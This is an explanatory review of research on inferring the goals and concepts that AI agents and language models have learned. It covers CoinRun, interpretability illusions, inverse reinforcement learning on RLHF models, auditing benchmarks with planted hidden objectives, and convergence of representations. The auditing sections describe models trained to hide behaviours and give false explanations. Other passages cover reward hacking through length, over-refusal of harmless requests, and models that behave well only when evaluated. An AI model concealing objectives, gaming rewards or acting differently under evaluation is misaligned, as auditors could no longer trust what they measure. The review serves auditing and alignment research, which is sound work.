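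There are also reasons for caution about how far the result extends. The 2023 paper calls ACE "proprietary" and does not explain how it works, so readers could not reproduce the agent from it. Armstrong and fellow researcher Rebecca Gorman work for Aligned AI, which develops the algorithm commercially, so it has an interest in the result. The 2025 paper does publish the method for programs that sort images or text into two classes, and notes that a patent is pending.

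The human's choice was easy because a picture can show a coin. Showing two rival meanings of "helpful" or "safe" in a pair of images would be much harder. The 50 extra levels also gave the agent most of what it needed, because the people who made them already knew to move the coin away from the end of the level.

Both methods aim to give a new system the right concept, whereas Ruth wants to know which concept an existing agent has. She could still use them. If she trained a network with several heads on the rewarded and unrewarded images from CoinRun, each head would be a candidate concept that fits the training data, including some she might not have named. She could then pick levels on which the heads disagree and watch where the agent goes.

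### Do the names of internal features hold up?

The network contains whatever the agent acts on, so studying it might reveal a concept that neither the observer nor the data suggested. But its internal features have no names. To name one, researchers usually collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. The name is then a human concept that fits a sample of inputs. It can still be wrong elsewhere, just as "seeks the coin" fit every ordinary level but not the others, so it needs to be tested on inputs of a different kind.

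*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined which sentences most strongly activated individual neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018. The study used more than 600,000 sentences from four collections. In a collection of questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". From those sentences, an observer would probably have concluded that the neuron responds to songs.

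In Wikipedia passages, however, the top sentences for the same neuron began with dates and described events, including a soccer club's plans for a stadium and an air battle in 1940. In a collection of novels, they were about people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. On average, the annotators found 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets that came from neurons, 82% of the sets that came from random combinations of neurons, and 14% of the sets of randomly picked sentences. Random combinations of neurons would not be expected to stand for anything in particular, so a clear pattern among a neuron's top examples is weak evidence that the neuron has a meaning of its own.

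Bolukbasi and colleagues offer two main explanations besides annotator error. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the extreme end of any direction tend to resemble each other. Each collection also covers only a narrow part of the language, and the collections differed enough that a simple classifier could identify which one a sentence came from using BERT's internal numbers.

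They also distinguish global concepts, which hold across everything the network processes, from dataset-level concepts, which hold only for one kind of text. They tracked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. It did for 27% of neuron-word pairs in the novels and 23% in the Wikipedia passages, but only about 6% showed a trend in the same direction in both. If a neuron's name is based on a dataset-level concept, more sentences from the same collection will keep confirming it.

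The names given to the CoinRun network's features have a similar problem. *Understanding RL Vision* labels one feature "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform". Every example picture for this feature contains a buzzsaw, so the examples alone suggest "buzzsaw". But during play, the feature often responds to platforms without one. Examples of this kind show only the most extreme cases, and an object that contributes only slightly to a feature can appear in nearly all of them.

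When jbkjr and Langosco applied the tools to levels with moved coins, they tested a feature's name outside the examples that had suggested it, and the feature no longer clearly picked out coins. However, they used the altered levels both to select the most important features and to measure how much each one affected the critic, so a coin feature might still exist there but have been too weak to be selected. One could check this by selecting the features on ordinary levels and then measuring their effect on the altered ones.

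If the coin feature mattered less on the altered levels, the network might be responding less to a coin in an unfamiliar place, or it might be responding as before while the critic gives that response less weight. The coin would be missing from what the network detects only in the first case. Even a name that passes every check only adds a candidate to the observer's list, because a network can represent things that don't influence what the agent does, such as the end wall that the CoinRun critic tracked.

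Developers can also train systems to find concepts automatically instead of naming existing features. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) warns that concepts learned without labels are especially likely to reflect accidental correlations in the data. In one case, a system trained on dashcam video formed concepts mainly from the background and ignored red lights. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) reports that common interpretability methods can also lead to misleading conclusions when they use simplified versions of a network.

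### Why the list stays open

Inference over construals compares only the construals that someone has written down. Methods that generate rival concepts have the same limit at a later stage. As Benoit and colleagues point out, if the first stage doesn't produce the right hypothesis, the second stage can't choose it.

Generating more hypotheses didn't work in experiments with either D-BAT or Diversify and Disambiguate. On the bird photographs, D-BAT's best hypothesis had a worst-group accuracy of 57.1% with both two and five hypotheses. Diversify and Disambiguate stayed between 48% and 52%, and its performance fell when the number of hypotheses became much larger.

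They also prove that diversity alone guarantees very little. A flexible network can give any combination of answers on the new examples, so 100 new examples with two possible answers each allow 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses that all fit the training data. One can choose 199 of these so that any two agree on at most half of the new examples, yet none does better than guessing. The methods work in practice because networks tend to form certain concepts and not others, and people happen to share some of those concepts. A person choosing among the results depends on that overlap.

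*Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes a method that offers an expert several sets of concepts to choose from. In experiments where the researchers knew the true concepts, the method found many of them. The researchers suspect that one version did worse because some of its proposals fell between two true concepts and matched neither.

Armstrong accepts that the list has no end. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him for AXRP, pointed out that the world is full of clocks, such as the Bitcoin blockchain, which gets longer nearly every day. For any concept, one can invent a variant that reverses when the chain reaches a certain length. Armstrong replied that the space of possible extrapolations is "always huge and growing", but that the space of useful and acceptable ones is not. He would ignore variants like Goodman's "grue" unless some evidence hints at a reversal.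 That is reasonable when people are choosing a goal. But an agent that already exists may have learned a concept that no person would find useful, and the evidence of a reversal may appear only in situations the agent hasn't met.

An observer could ask someone else, perhaps a capable AI model, to extend the list of hypotheses. But the helper usually works from a description, which may already leave out what matters. *Value generalisation 2: the missing hole in AIs' abilities*, a 2026 forum post, gives an example based on the story that Diogenes held up a plucked chicken to mock Plato's definition of man as a featherless biped. The prompt described someone who grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this fellow is not human, being small, pale and a bit stupid. Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's model, defended the fellow's humanity. It mentioned Diogenes but did not suggest that the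 fellow might be a chicken. This was a single, deliberately misleading prompt, but the answer was sensible given the description.

An observer can leave room for a hypothesis that nobody has named. Suppose Ruth had given 5% of her initial probability to "some other goal" and split the rest equally between the coin and wandering. This catch-all comes with no predictions, so she has to supply them. She might assume that it fits the agent's behavior on ordinary levels as well as the coin hypothesis does, and that an agent with an unknown goal would go to a moved coin half of the time.

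After ten ordinary levels, Ruth would give the coin a probability of about 90% and the catch-all, "some other goal", about 10%. More ordinary levels would never change the odds between the two. If the agent then ran past one moved coin, the catch-all would rise to 51%, and to 90% after a second. Without the catch-all, she would still have been more than 98% sure that the goal was the coin after the first moved coin. Ruth would then know that her list was missing something, but she would have no better prediction for the next unfamiliar level than the one she had made up for the catch-all.

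## What happens when the goals of language models are inferred this way?

The evidence for a language model's goal is text. Researchers who apply IRL to language models usually treat the prompt as the situation and the whole answer as a single action, so there are no later steps to plan for.

Many language models go through a late stage of training called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model scores their answers. To infer what RLHF taught a model, researchers give the same prompts to the trained model and to a baseline copy from before RLHF. They look for a reward that ranks the trained model's answer above the baseline's in as many pairs as possible, and interpret this reward as the trained model's objective.

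Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, describe an answer *o* by a list of numbers, φ₁(*o*), φ₂(*o*) and so on, which they take from inside the network. The reward is a weighted sum of these numbers:

*R*(*o*) = θ₁φ₁(*o*) + θ₂φ₂(*o*) + …

The method has to infer the weights θ. It assumes that the trained model's answer *o*⁺ wins against the baseline's answer *o*⁻ with this probability:

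P(*o*⁺ beats *o*⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α [*R*(*o*⁺) − *R*(*o*⁻)]))

If α is 1, an answer whose reward is 2 points higher than another's wins 88% of the time. Bou and colleagues apply Bayes' rule to the weights, so they obtain a distribution over rewards instead of a single reward.

The pairs show only what differs between the two models. For example, both write fluent sentences, so the pairs reveal little about how much fluency matters.

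### Recovering a reward that the researchers chose

Three studies tested such methods on models that the researchers had trained themselves with a known reward. One is Bou and colleagues' study. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) gives extra weight to pairs that are hard to explain, and *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looks for reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what people wanted.

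| Study | Language models | Reward used in training | Test on a different kind of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bou and colleagues | Seven, with 70 million to 8 billion parameters | A toxicity classifier; in a second experiment, a model that scores helpfulness | Prompts with irrelevant keywords inserted |
| Patel and colleagues | Four, with 135 to 410 million parameters | The same toxicity classifier | Online comments that people had labeled as toxic or not |
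| Beigi and colleagues | Mainly Llama-2-7B, with 7 billion parameters | Five different reward models | None for the recovered reward |

Bou and colleagues' inferred reward ranked the trained model's answer higher in about 75% of toxicity pairs for a model with 1 billion parameters and 77% for one with 8 billion. For helpfulness, it did so in about 73% of pairs for both models. Beigi and colleagues' inferred reward agreed with the true one on 84% to 88% of comparisons between answers. The rank correlation between the two rewards was 0.81 to 0.89, where 1 would mean they ranked the answers in the same order.

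These figures compare the inferred reward with the one the researchers used in training, which may not be the trained model's objective. As with the CoinRun agent, recovering the training reward exactly could still lead to wrong predictions about the model's behavior. A model trained against a toxicity classifier might learn to avoid swear words or to avoid sensitive topics, and the two habits could earn nearly the same score on the training prompts.

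### Does the set of fitting rewards really shrink?

To reduce the ambiguity as well as measure it, Bou and colleagues split the pairs into five rounds and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They track the logarithm of the determinant of the weights' covariance matrix, which falls as the distribution narrows. For the model with 1 billion parameters, this logarithm was −196 after a single round of fitting and −897 after the five-round procedure.

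This reduction is large because it adds up small changes in many weights. The model represents text with 2,048 numbers. If each has its own weight, the standard deviation of a typical weight fell by only about 16%. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the evidence arrives in one batch or five. So either the single round used less data, or the extra narrowing came from Bou and colleagues' approximation of the posterior.

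This approximation treats the weights as independent, which can hide the ambiguity that matters here. Suppose a reward has two features, "coin" and "right-hand end", each scored +1 if present and −1 if absent. An observer starts with a standard deviation of 1 for each weight, then measures the reward 100 times, with noise of standard deviation 1, in situations where both features are present. The measurements give information only about the sum of the two weights. The table shows the observer's uncertainty about the reward with and without the approximation.

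| Situation | Standard deviation, exact calculation | Standard deviation, weights treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| Coin at the right-hand end | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Coin elsewhere | 1.41 | 0.14 |

In the exact calculation, the observer is as unsure about a moved coin as it was before taking any measurements. With the approximation, the observer is about equally confident in both cases. The features inside a language model often overlap too, so a narrow posterior may give little information about which of them the reward depends on.

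The distribution is better at flagging text that is unusual as a whole. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and measured the uncertainty in the inferred reward for each answer. In 86% to 88% of random pairings, the uncertainty was higher for the answer to a prompt with the keywords than for the answer to a clean prompt. The toxicity classifier's score told the two apart in only 55% to 58% of pairings, barely better than chance.

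They also found that uncertainty rose almost exactly in step with an answer's distance from the training data (a correlation of 0.989). Much of this follows from the method, because if the weights are independent and similarly uncertain, the uncertainty about an answer depends almost entirely on how far its features are from their averages. A moved coin combines familiar features in a new way, so it can still be close to the average.

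Patel and colleagues try to shrink the set of rewards that fit by concentrating on failures, the pairs of answers that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or nearly ties. A second part of their reward model trains only on these pairs and has to separate the two answers by a wider margin. They prove that stricter requirements leave fewer possible rewards, and conclude that the distance from the true reward cannot increase. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a smaller set can exclude the true reward, for instance if the trained model wrote the more toxic answer in some pair and the method requires ranking that answer higher.

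Their own measurements show the problem. The first score in the table measures how well a reward separates toxic from non-toxic text. The distance measures how much the inferred reward differs from the true one after removing differences of scale, so lower is better.

| Method | Classification score (F1) | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Extra weight on failures, identified with the true labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
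| Extra weight on failures, identified without labels | 0.802 | 0.822 |

Patel and colleagues write that the version without labels comes closest to the true reward, but in these figures it is the farthest from it, even though it classifies best. It is also the only failure-weighted version an auditor could use without knowing the true reward. An inferred reward can therefore get better at classifying texts while its scores move away from those used to train the model.

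Beigi and colleagues make an assumption that removes most of the ambiguity. They suppose that RLHF produced the best possible balance between earning reward and staying close to the baseline. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, the reward must then be:

*R*(*x*, *y*) = β log( P_trained(*y* | *x*) / P_baseline(*y* | *x*) ) + a constant for each prompt

Here β sets how strongly training penalized changes from the baseline. If the trained model gives an answer 20% of the time and the baseline gives it 5%, the answer's reward is β log 4 (about 1.39β) plus the constant. Beigi and colleagues prove that their method determines the reward up to that constant.

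But this reward comes close to restating the behavior, because it records which answers became more likely on each prompt. It doesn't constrain rewards on untried prompts, where Beigi and colleagues' reward network has to generalize and its inductive bias influences the result. They say they want a reward that explains the observed change, not necessarily the one used in training.

*Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) suggests reporting all the rewards that fit the behavior and using them to limit the probability of harmful actions in new conditions.

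### Training a new model on the inferred reward

All three studies also trained the baseline on the inferred reward and compared the result with training on the true one. This is a harder test than ranking pairs, because training pushes the baseline toward answers that the reward overrates.

In Bou and colleagues' experiment, the reward from the first round failed the test, because the model that trained on it produced fragments such as "Edit. And", which contain no toxic words but make no sense. The pairs contained little evidence about how to score such fragments, since neither the baseline nor the trained model normally wrote them. The problem would have been hard to detect from accuracy on pairs, as a single round of fitting ranked 76.0% of them correctly and the five-round procedure 75.2%. Models that trained on the rewards from later rounds wrote fluent text and became about as non-toxic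 as a model that trained on the true reward.

Patel and colleagues reduced toxic output to about 6% with their failure-weighted reward, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the true reward. Beigi and colleagues asked GPT-4 to choose between answers from the original trained model and answers from a model trained on their recovered reward. GPT-4 chose the second model's answers between 45.8% and 49.2% of the time, where 50% would mean that the two models were equally good.

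In another comparison, Beigi and colleagues' method reached 48.1%, while direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on the pairs without building a separate reward model, reached 49.6%. So training can copy the behavior without identifying an objective that people can read. The comparisons used the same kinds of prompts as training, so they couldn't distinguish between objectives that agree on those prompts.

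### Was "non-toxic" compared with other labels?

A friendly sentence with a swear word and a politely worded threat would each distinguish "non-toxic" from "contains no swear words". None of the three studies tested the trained model on a set of such cases.

Patel and colleagues came closest by dividing toxicity into obscenity, threats, insults and attacks on someone's identity. They trained reward models on one type and tested them on the others. Models trained on identity attacks did well on obscenity, which suggests that the two share cues, while threats were the most distinct type. On 10,000 labeled comments from a different source, their main reward classified 82.5% correctly, against 77.0% for standard IRL.

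This test measures whether the reward matches human judgments of toxicity on a different kind of text. It doesn't test whether the language model avoids toxicity in new situations, because the model didn't write the comments. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the reward is specialized to the task and may not capture the model's broader preferences.

Beigi and colleagues compared rival descriptions when they knew which rival to look for. For example, a model that seems to seek good answers may instead seek long ones, because reward models often favor length. The researchers broke their recovered reward into features, collected answers they knew to be reward-hacked, and looked for features that added an unusually large amount to the reward on those answers. For length, they found 22 features, which were grouped by GPT-4o's descriptions as wordy elaboration, restatement, needless caveats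 and padding.

Beigi and colleagues then retrained the models with a penalty on these features. In a separate experiment on excessive caution, this method reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. This is better evidence of what causes the behavior than the names of the features, because changing the supposed cause changed the behavior. But the method needs about 100 to 500 examples of hacking, and they note that this limits its use against unanticipated kinds. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), which infers rewards from human writing, the model also learned to exploit a length feature in the reward. Refitting the reward during training suppressed this.

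Some rival goals are difficult to test because the test affects the behavior. "Behaves well" and "behaves well when someone is evaluating it" predict the same behavior in every evaluation that the model recognizes as one. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual results on identifying rewards assume that an agent's behavior doesn't depend on how observers collect the data. If a model can tell that it is being evaluated, a finite number of tests may not determine its objective.

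### Finding an objective that someone planted

Researchers can also train an unusual behavior into a model and ask investigators to find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviors, such as a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. The investigator, an AI agent, questioned a model and then submitted up to ten guesses. It faced the same problem of describing a goal from behavior, although it did not fit a reward.

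A second AI model judged whether any guess strongly implied the planted behavior. With ordinary chat access, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which generated many document openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Success also depended on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behavior. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate ranged from 22.2% for the hardest group of models to 51.3% for the easiest.

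Some of the agent's wrong answers were close to correct. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The agent had summaries that described this directly, but mistook it for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Both descriptions fit many conversations, but they differ when the user has said nothing to agree with.

Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this by asking ordinary questions. When it could make the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model generated users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the hypothesis it had been missing. With this method, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

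The success rates do not show how often the judge accepted a near miss, which could matter a great deal when an agent has ten guesses. Suppose a judge accepts each near miss with a probability of 20%, independently of the others, and a list contains three near misses and no correct guess. The list would still pass 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the time. These numbers are invented, and the real judge's instructions rule out vague guesses. Researchers could measure the actual rate by giving the judge descriptions they had deliberately made slightly wrong.

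The planted description can also be wrong. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models before using them. Each had to show its documented behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unmodified model. Only 7 passed, so an investigator who accurately described one of the other 6 might have been marked wrong.

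In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted known rules in models so that they could check inferred rules exactly, without a judge. They trained 720 small models to answer yes or no from ten fields, such as a car's price and color, using a rule that depended on one to four of them. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions and wrote a rule, which another model applied to 90 new cases. The table gives the results for models that were not trained to explain themselves. The field score measures how well the fields in the investigator's rule match the true ones.

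| Fields in the true rule | New decisions predicted correctly | Field score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 92.5% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 75.5% |
| 3 | 64.5% | 44.5% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 34.0% |

An attribution tool that estimated each field's contribution to the decision raised the average field score from 61.6% to 78.4%, but raised accuracy in predicting decisions only from 75.0% to 79.7%. Guessing would get about half of them right. Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to the exact thresholds in the rules, which were hard to recover. So an investigator can get much closer to the right concept while predicting decisions only slightly better.

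Asking the models for their reasons raised accuracy to 81.8% when Zhong and colleagues had trained them to explain their rules truthfully. When the researchers had trained the models to give a false explanation that named unrelated fields, accuracy was 73.1%, slightly lower than with no explanation.

Several tools for looking inside the models gave no reliable benefit in these tests, including sparse autoencoders, which Beigi and colleagues used to break up their reward. But *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find three planted objectives in each of two models, one of which was to promote an invented dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse. Because the researchers knew which prompts brought out each objective, they could compare the network's activity on those prompts with its activity on ordinary ones. The features that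 differed most responded to text that named the brand, and suppressing the selected features eliminated the planted behavior.

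## Will capable systems come to share human concepts anyway?

Researchers planted the objectives in AuditBench and the rules in Pando, so each had a correct description in human terms. An objective that arises by itself in training may have no such description, because the network may sort situations by a rule that people have no word for. How often that happens depends on whether capable systems tend to form human concepts.

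"The system shares a human concept" can mean three things. The system may have the concept, meaning that something inside it separates the cases that fall under the concept from those that don't. It may apply the concept correctly, including in unusual cases. Or its goal may be built on that concept rather than on a proxy. Most of the evidence is about having concepts, some is about applying them, and very little is about goals.

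### Summaries that any learner would use

The natural abstraction hypothesis of AI alignment researcher John Wentworth gives a theoretical reason to expect shared concepts. Wentworth usually uses "abstraction" to mean summarizing the information in one part of the world that is relevant far away from it. A one-liter bottle of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but someone across the room needs to know only the pressure and the strength of the glass to tell whether it will burst. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of learning systems will arrive at approximately the same ones. Wentworth argues that something like this must often be true for science to work as it does, because nobody could repeat an experiment in another laboratory if its result depended on every detail of its surroundings.

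In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) wrote out formal proofs of several of Wentworth's results. One of these, the Telephone theorem, concerns a chain in which each stage receives information only from the stage before. Over a long chain, information about the start is either passed on almost undiminished or lost. For example, if a yes-or-no signal has a 10% chance of flipping at each stage, after 20 stages it matches the original 50.6% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. A quantity that every stage passes on exactly survives. A learner of any design at the far end can learn only from the quantities that survive.

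Chan and colleagues nevertheless criticize the agenda's progress and its relevance to alignment. A direct test would need an algorithm that reliably identifies the abstractions in an environment and writes them in a standard form. Wentworth called this an "abstraction thermometer" in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021).

One objection is that the information that matters may depend on the learner's goal. Soto (2024) raised this with Wentworth in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, using the example of pressure, which is a good summary for someone worried about a gas bottle but useless to someone who has to follow a single molecule. Wentworth's claim also covers only most human concepts, and AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022) discusses unnatural abstractions in humans. The exceptions could matter a lot if they include concepts such as "helpful"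 or "fair", which people want AI systems to act on.

### Do networks represent the world alike?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar prediction about neural networks and supports it with measurements. It proposes that networks with different designs, data and training objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which people see only the shadows of real things.

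A network represents each input as a list of numbers. The lists of two networks aren't directly comparable, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each network places close together. For each input, they measured the share of its nearest neighbors that the two networks had in common. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks resembled each other more than the weak ones did. They then gave Wikipedia captions to language models and the matching pictures to vision models. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbors matched those of the vision models.

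But the match was far from complete. The highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, which means that the two models shared an average of 1.6 of the ten nearest neighbors for each input. Unrelated models would share about 0.1 neighbors if there were 1,024 inputs, the number in a later study that followed the same procedure. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference. Some of it comes from the captions, since scores rose when they used more detailed ones.

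Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Each additional task rules out some of the representations that worked for the earlier tasks, much as a new kind of level rules out some of the 64 rules that fit ordinary CoinRun levels. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best solution. Deep networks also favor simple solutions, a tendency that Huh and colleagues expect to strengthen with size.

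This reasoning applies to systems trained for many tasks. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that a special-purpose system may do better with shortcuts detached from reality. There is a hint of this in their data: CLIP vision models, which learn from pictures together with text, were the most closely aligned with language models, but became less so after further training on a single classification task. An agent trained only to play CoinRun is an extreme example of a special-purpose system.

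*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the apparent convergence came from how it was measured. Several common measures give a positive score even to unrelated networks, and the score rises with the length of the lists of numbers the networks use to represent inputs. Researchers also usually report the best match over all pairs of layers, so deeper networks get more chances to match by luck. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, while two 40-layer networks have 1,600.

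To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs so that captions no longer belonged to their pictures, and recorded the score τ that shuffled data exceeded at most 5% of the time. They then rescaled the real score *s*:

corrected score = (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if *s* is below τ

The correction shrinks a score of 0.5 to 0.17 if shuffled data can reach 0.4. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, one widely used measure of overall similarity had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' capability before the correction and 0.45 after it. The nearest-neighbor measure's correlation stayed near 0.85. More capable language models agreed more with the vision models on which inputs are neighbors, but not on how far apart the inputs are.

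*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that agreement on relations extends beyond local neighborhoods, which is more favorable to the original hypothesis. It also finds that convergence weakens substantially as the test requires closer agreement on distances. So the two studies differ about large-scale structure, but both find that exact distances converge much less. Two networks can therefore both place a robin among other small birds and still draw the boundary of "bird" in different places.

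*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but notes that there is no consensus on what the representations converge to. They may converge to the structure of the world, or to the photographs, text and code that people have produced, which nearly all of these models learn from. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often set out to build systems that resemble people. For a chatbot, the cause of convergence hardly matters as long as its successors learn from the same material. It matters more for an agent that learns mainly by trial and error. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), the extension of the hypothesis to models that predict the effects of actions is largely unexplored.

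### What people and networks find similar

Networks could resemble each other and still differ from people. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) compared the two directly in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They used 4.7 million human judgments, covering 1,854 objects, in which a person looked at pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. They then computed 20 million such choices for VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, by pairing the two pictures with the most similar activations and counting the third as the odd one out.

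Mahner and colleagues derived dimensions, such as "food-related" or "round", that predict each set of choices, and found 68 for people and 70 for the network. The two resulting tables of similarities had a correlation of 0.55, and the best-matched individual dimensions reached 0.80. Most human dimensions concerned what a thing is, while many of the network's concerned how it looks or mixed the two. Four other networks showed the same bias toward appearance, though it was weaker in CLIP.

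Both people and the network had a dimension related to animals, and typical animals scored high on both. But some pictures of animals scored very low on the network's dimension, while cages and wire mesh scored high, perhaps because photographs of animals often include them. Heat maps and artificially generated pictures had suggested that the network's dimensions meant what their labels implied. Mahner and colleagues found the differences only when they looked for pictures that scored high for people and low for the network, or the reverse. They also found that people and the network often made the same choice using different dimensions.

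VGG-16 learned from a fixed set of 1,000 picture categories, so it is a weak test of what capable systems do. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study in which Du and colleagues gave the same task to ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. Most of the 66 dimensions derived from the models' choices were easy to interpret and close to the human ones. This favors convergence in models much broader than VGG-16, though they are several generations old.

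Newer results are mixed. In *Aligned Machine* (2026), models that turn text and images into lists of numbers agreed with human comparisons of pictures 58.5% to 63.5% of the time, and less often when text was involved. If each comparison was a choice between two options, guessing would reach 50%. With only 100 picture comparisons, each figure has a margin of error of nearly ten points either way. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found that models matched people's ratings of sentences fairly well, with GPT-4 the closest. But models agreed with people on how similar the sentences were to one another much less than people agreed among themselves.

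Developers can also train models to have more human-like concepts. E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, trained models that handle both text and images to align with 66 dimensions derived from the human judgments. The models stayed competitive on standard tests and became more consistent with those judgments, so capability alone had not closed the gap.

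### Defining a concept and applying it

A system that has a concept should be able to use it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models can apply concepts they define correctly. The title refers to Potemkin villages, facades with nothing behind them.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people's mistakes are consistent and limited in kind. Someone who wrongly believes that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku. Since people misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways, a few well-chosen questions, called a keystone, can rule out all of them. A language model may be able to misunderstand a concept in ways no person would, and could then answer every keystone question correctly and still have the wrong concept. The examiner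 would be in Ruth's position, with a list of possible misunderstandings that leaves out the real one.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples, write an example under given constraints, and edit one so that it did or did not fit the concept. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that they didn't.

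| Task after a correct definition | Reported "potemkin rate" | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify examples | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Write an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The first two columns differ because the researchers doubled the classification error rate. Guessing gets half of those questions right, so after doubling, a score of 1 means guessing. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a forum post, objects that the doubling makes the figures look worse, though it mistakenly halves the other two rates as well. Its more important complaint is that the study has no human baseline. Students often memorize definitions that they can't apply, so nobody knows how many people would fail the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of failures that they believe no person who understood the concept would make, but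 these examples don't measure how often people would fail.

The models also contradicted themselves. When asked whether an example they had written fit the concept, they gave answers that conflicted with the original request in about 11% of cases overall, about 32% for GPT-4o, and under 2% for the reasoning model o3-mini. This suggests that some failures come from using a concept inconsistently rather than from consistently using a different one. Inconsistent use is a different problem for an observer, because no single description, human or otherwise, will fit it.

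The closest follow-up with newer models is *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), which tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on 491 concepts. Each model produced something with a required property and then judged whether its output had that property. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement averaged 0.89 when a model had written one valid example and 0.60 when it had listed several. GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 and 0.55.

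A model can apply a concept consistently and still be wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig also looked at medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed, and found that more consistent models reproduced more of them, even after controlling for the models' scores on medical questions. This pattern appeared only in comparisons between models. Within a single model, the concepts it applied more consistently were no more prone to mistakes. The researchers note that a habit of answering "yes" could account for some of the measured consistency.

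Other recent tests also compare what models know with what they do, and the results vary. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), a Llama model recognized characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions that required applying this knowledge. Part of the gap was recoverable, so the model had some ability it wasn't using. On other tests the gap was small, and a Qwen model did better at applying than at recognizing. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tests strategy in a market game. GPT-4.1-mini described the right strategy in roughly 30% of cases but almost never carried it out. In one of five conditions, GPT-5-mini described the right strategy and carried it out equally often, 25.9% of the time.

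*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can work out concepts from examples, using 1,600 generated puzzles about 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows three pairs of colored grids, and the model has to find the rule and apply it to ten new grids. The best open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.48% of the new grids right, but every model got all ten right in fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If a model either applied the right rule perfectly or failed on every grid, the two percentages would be about the same. If Qwen's mistakes were spread at random, it would get all ten right in only about 1% of the puzzles. The results lie between these cases, which suggests that models often find a rule that works on most grids and fails on some.

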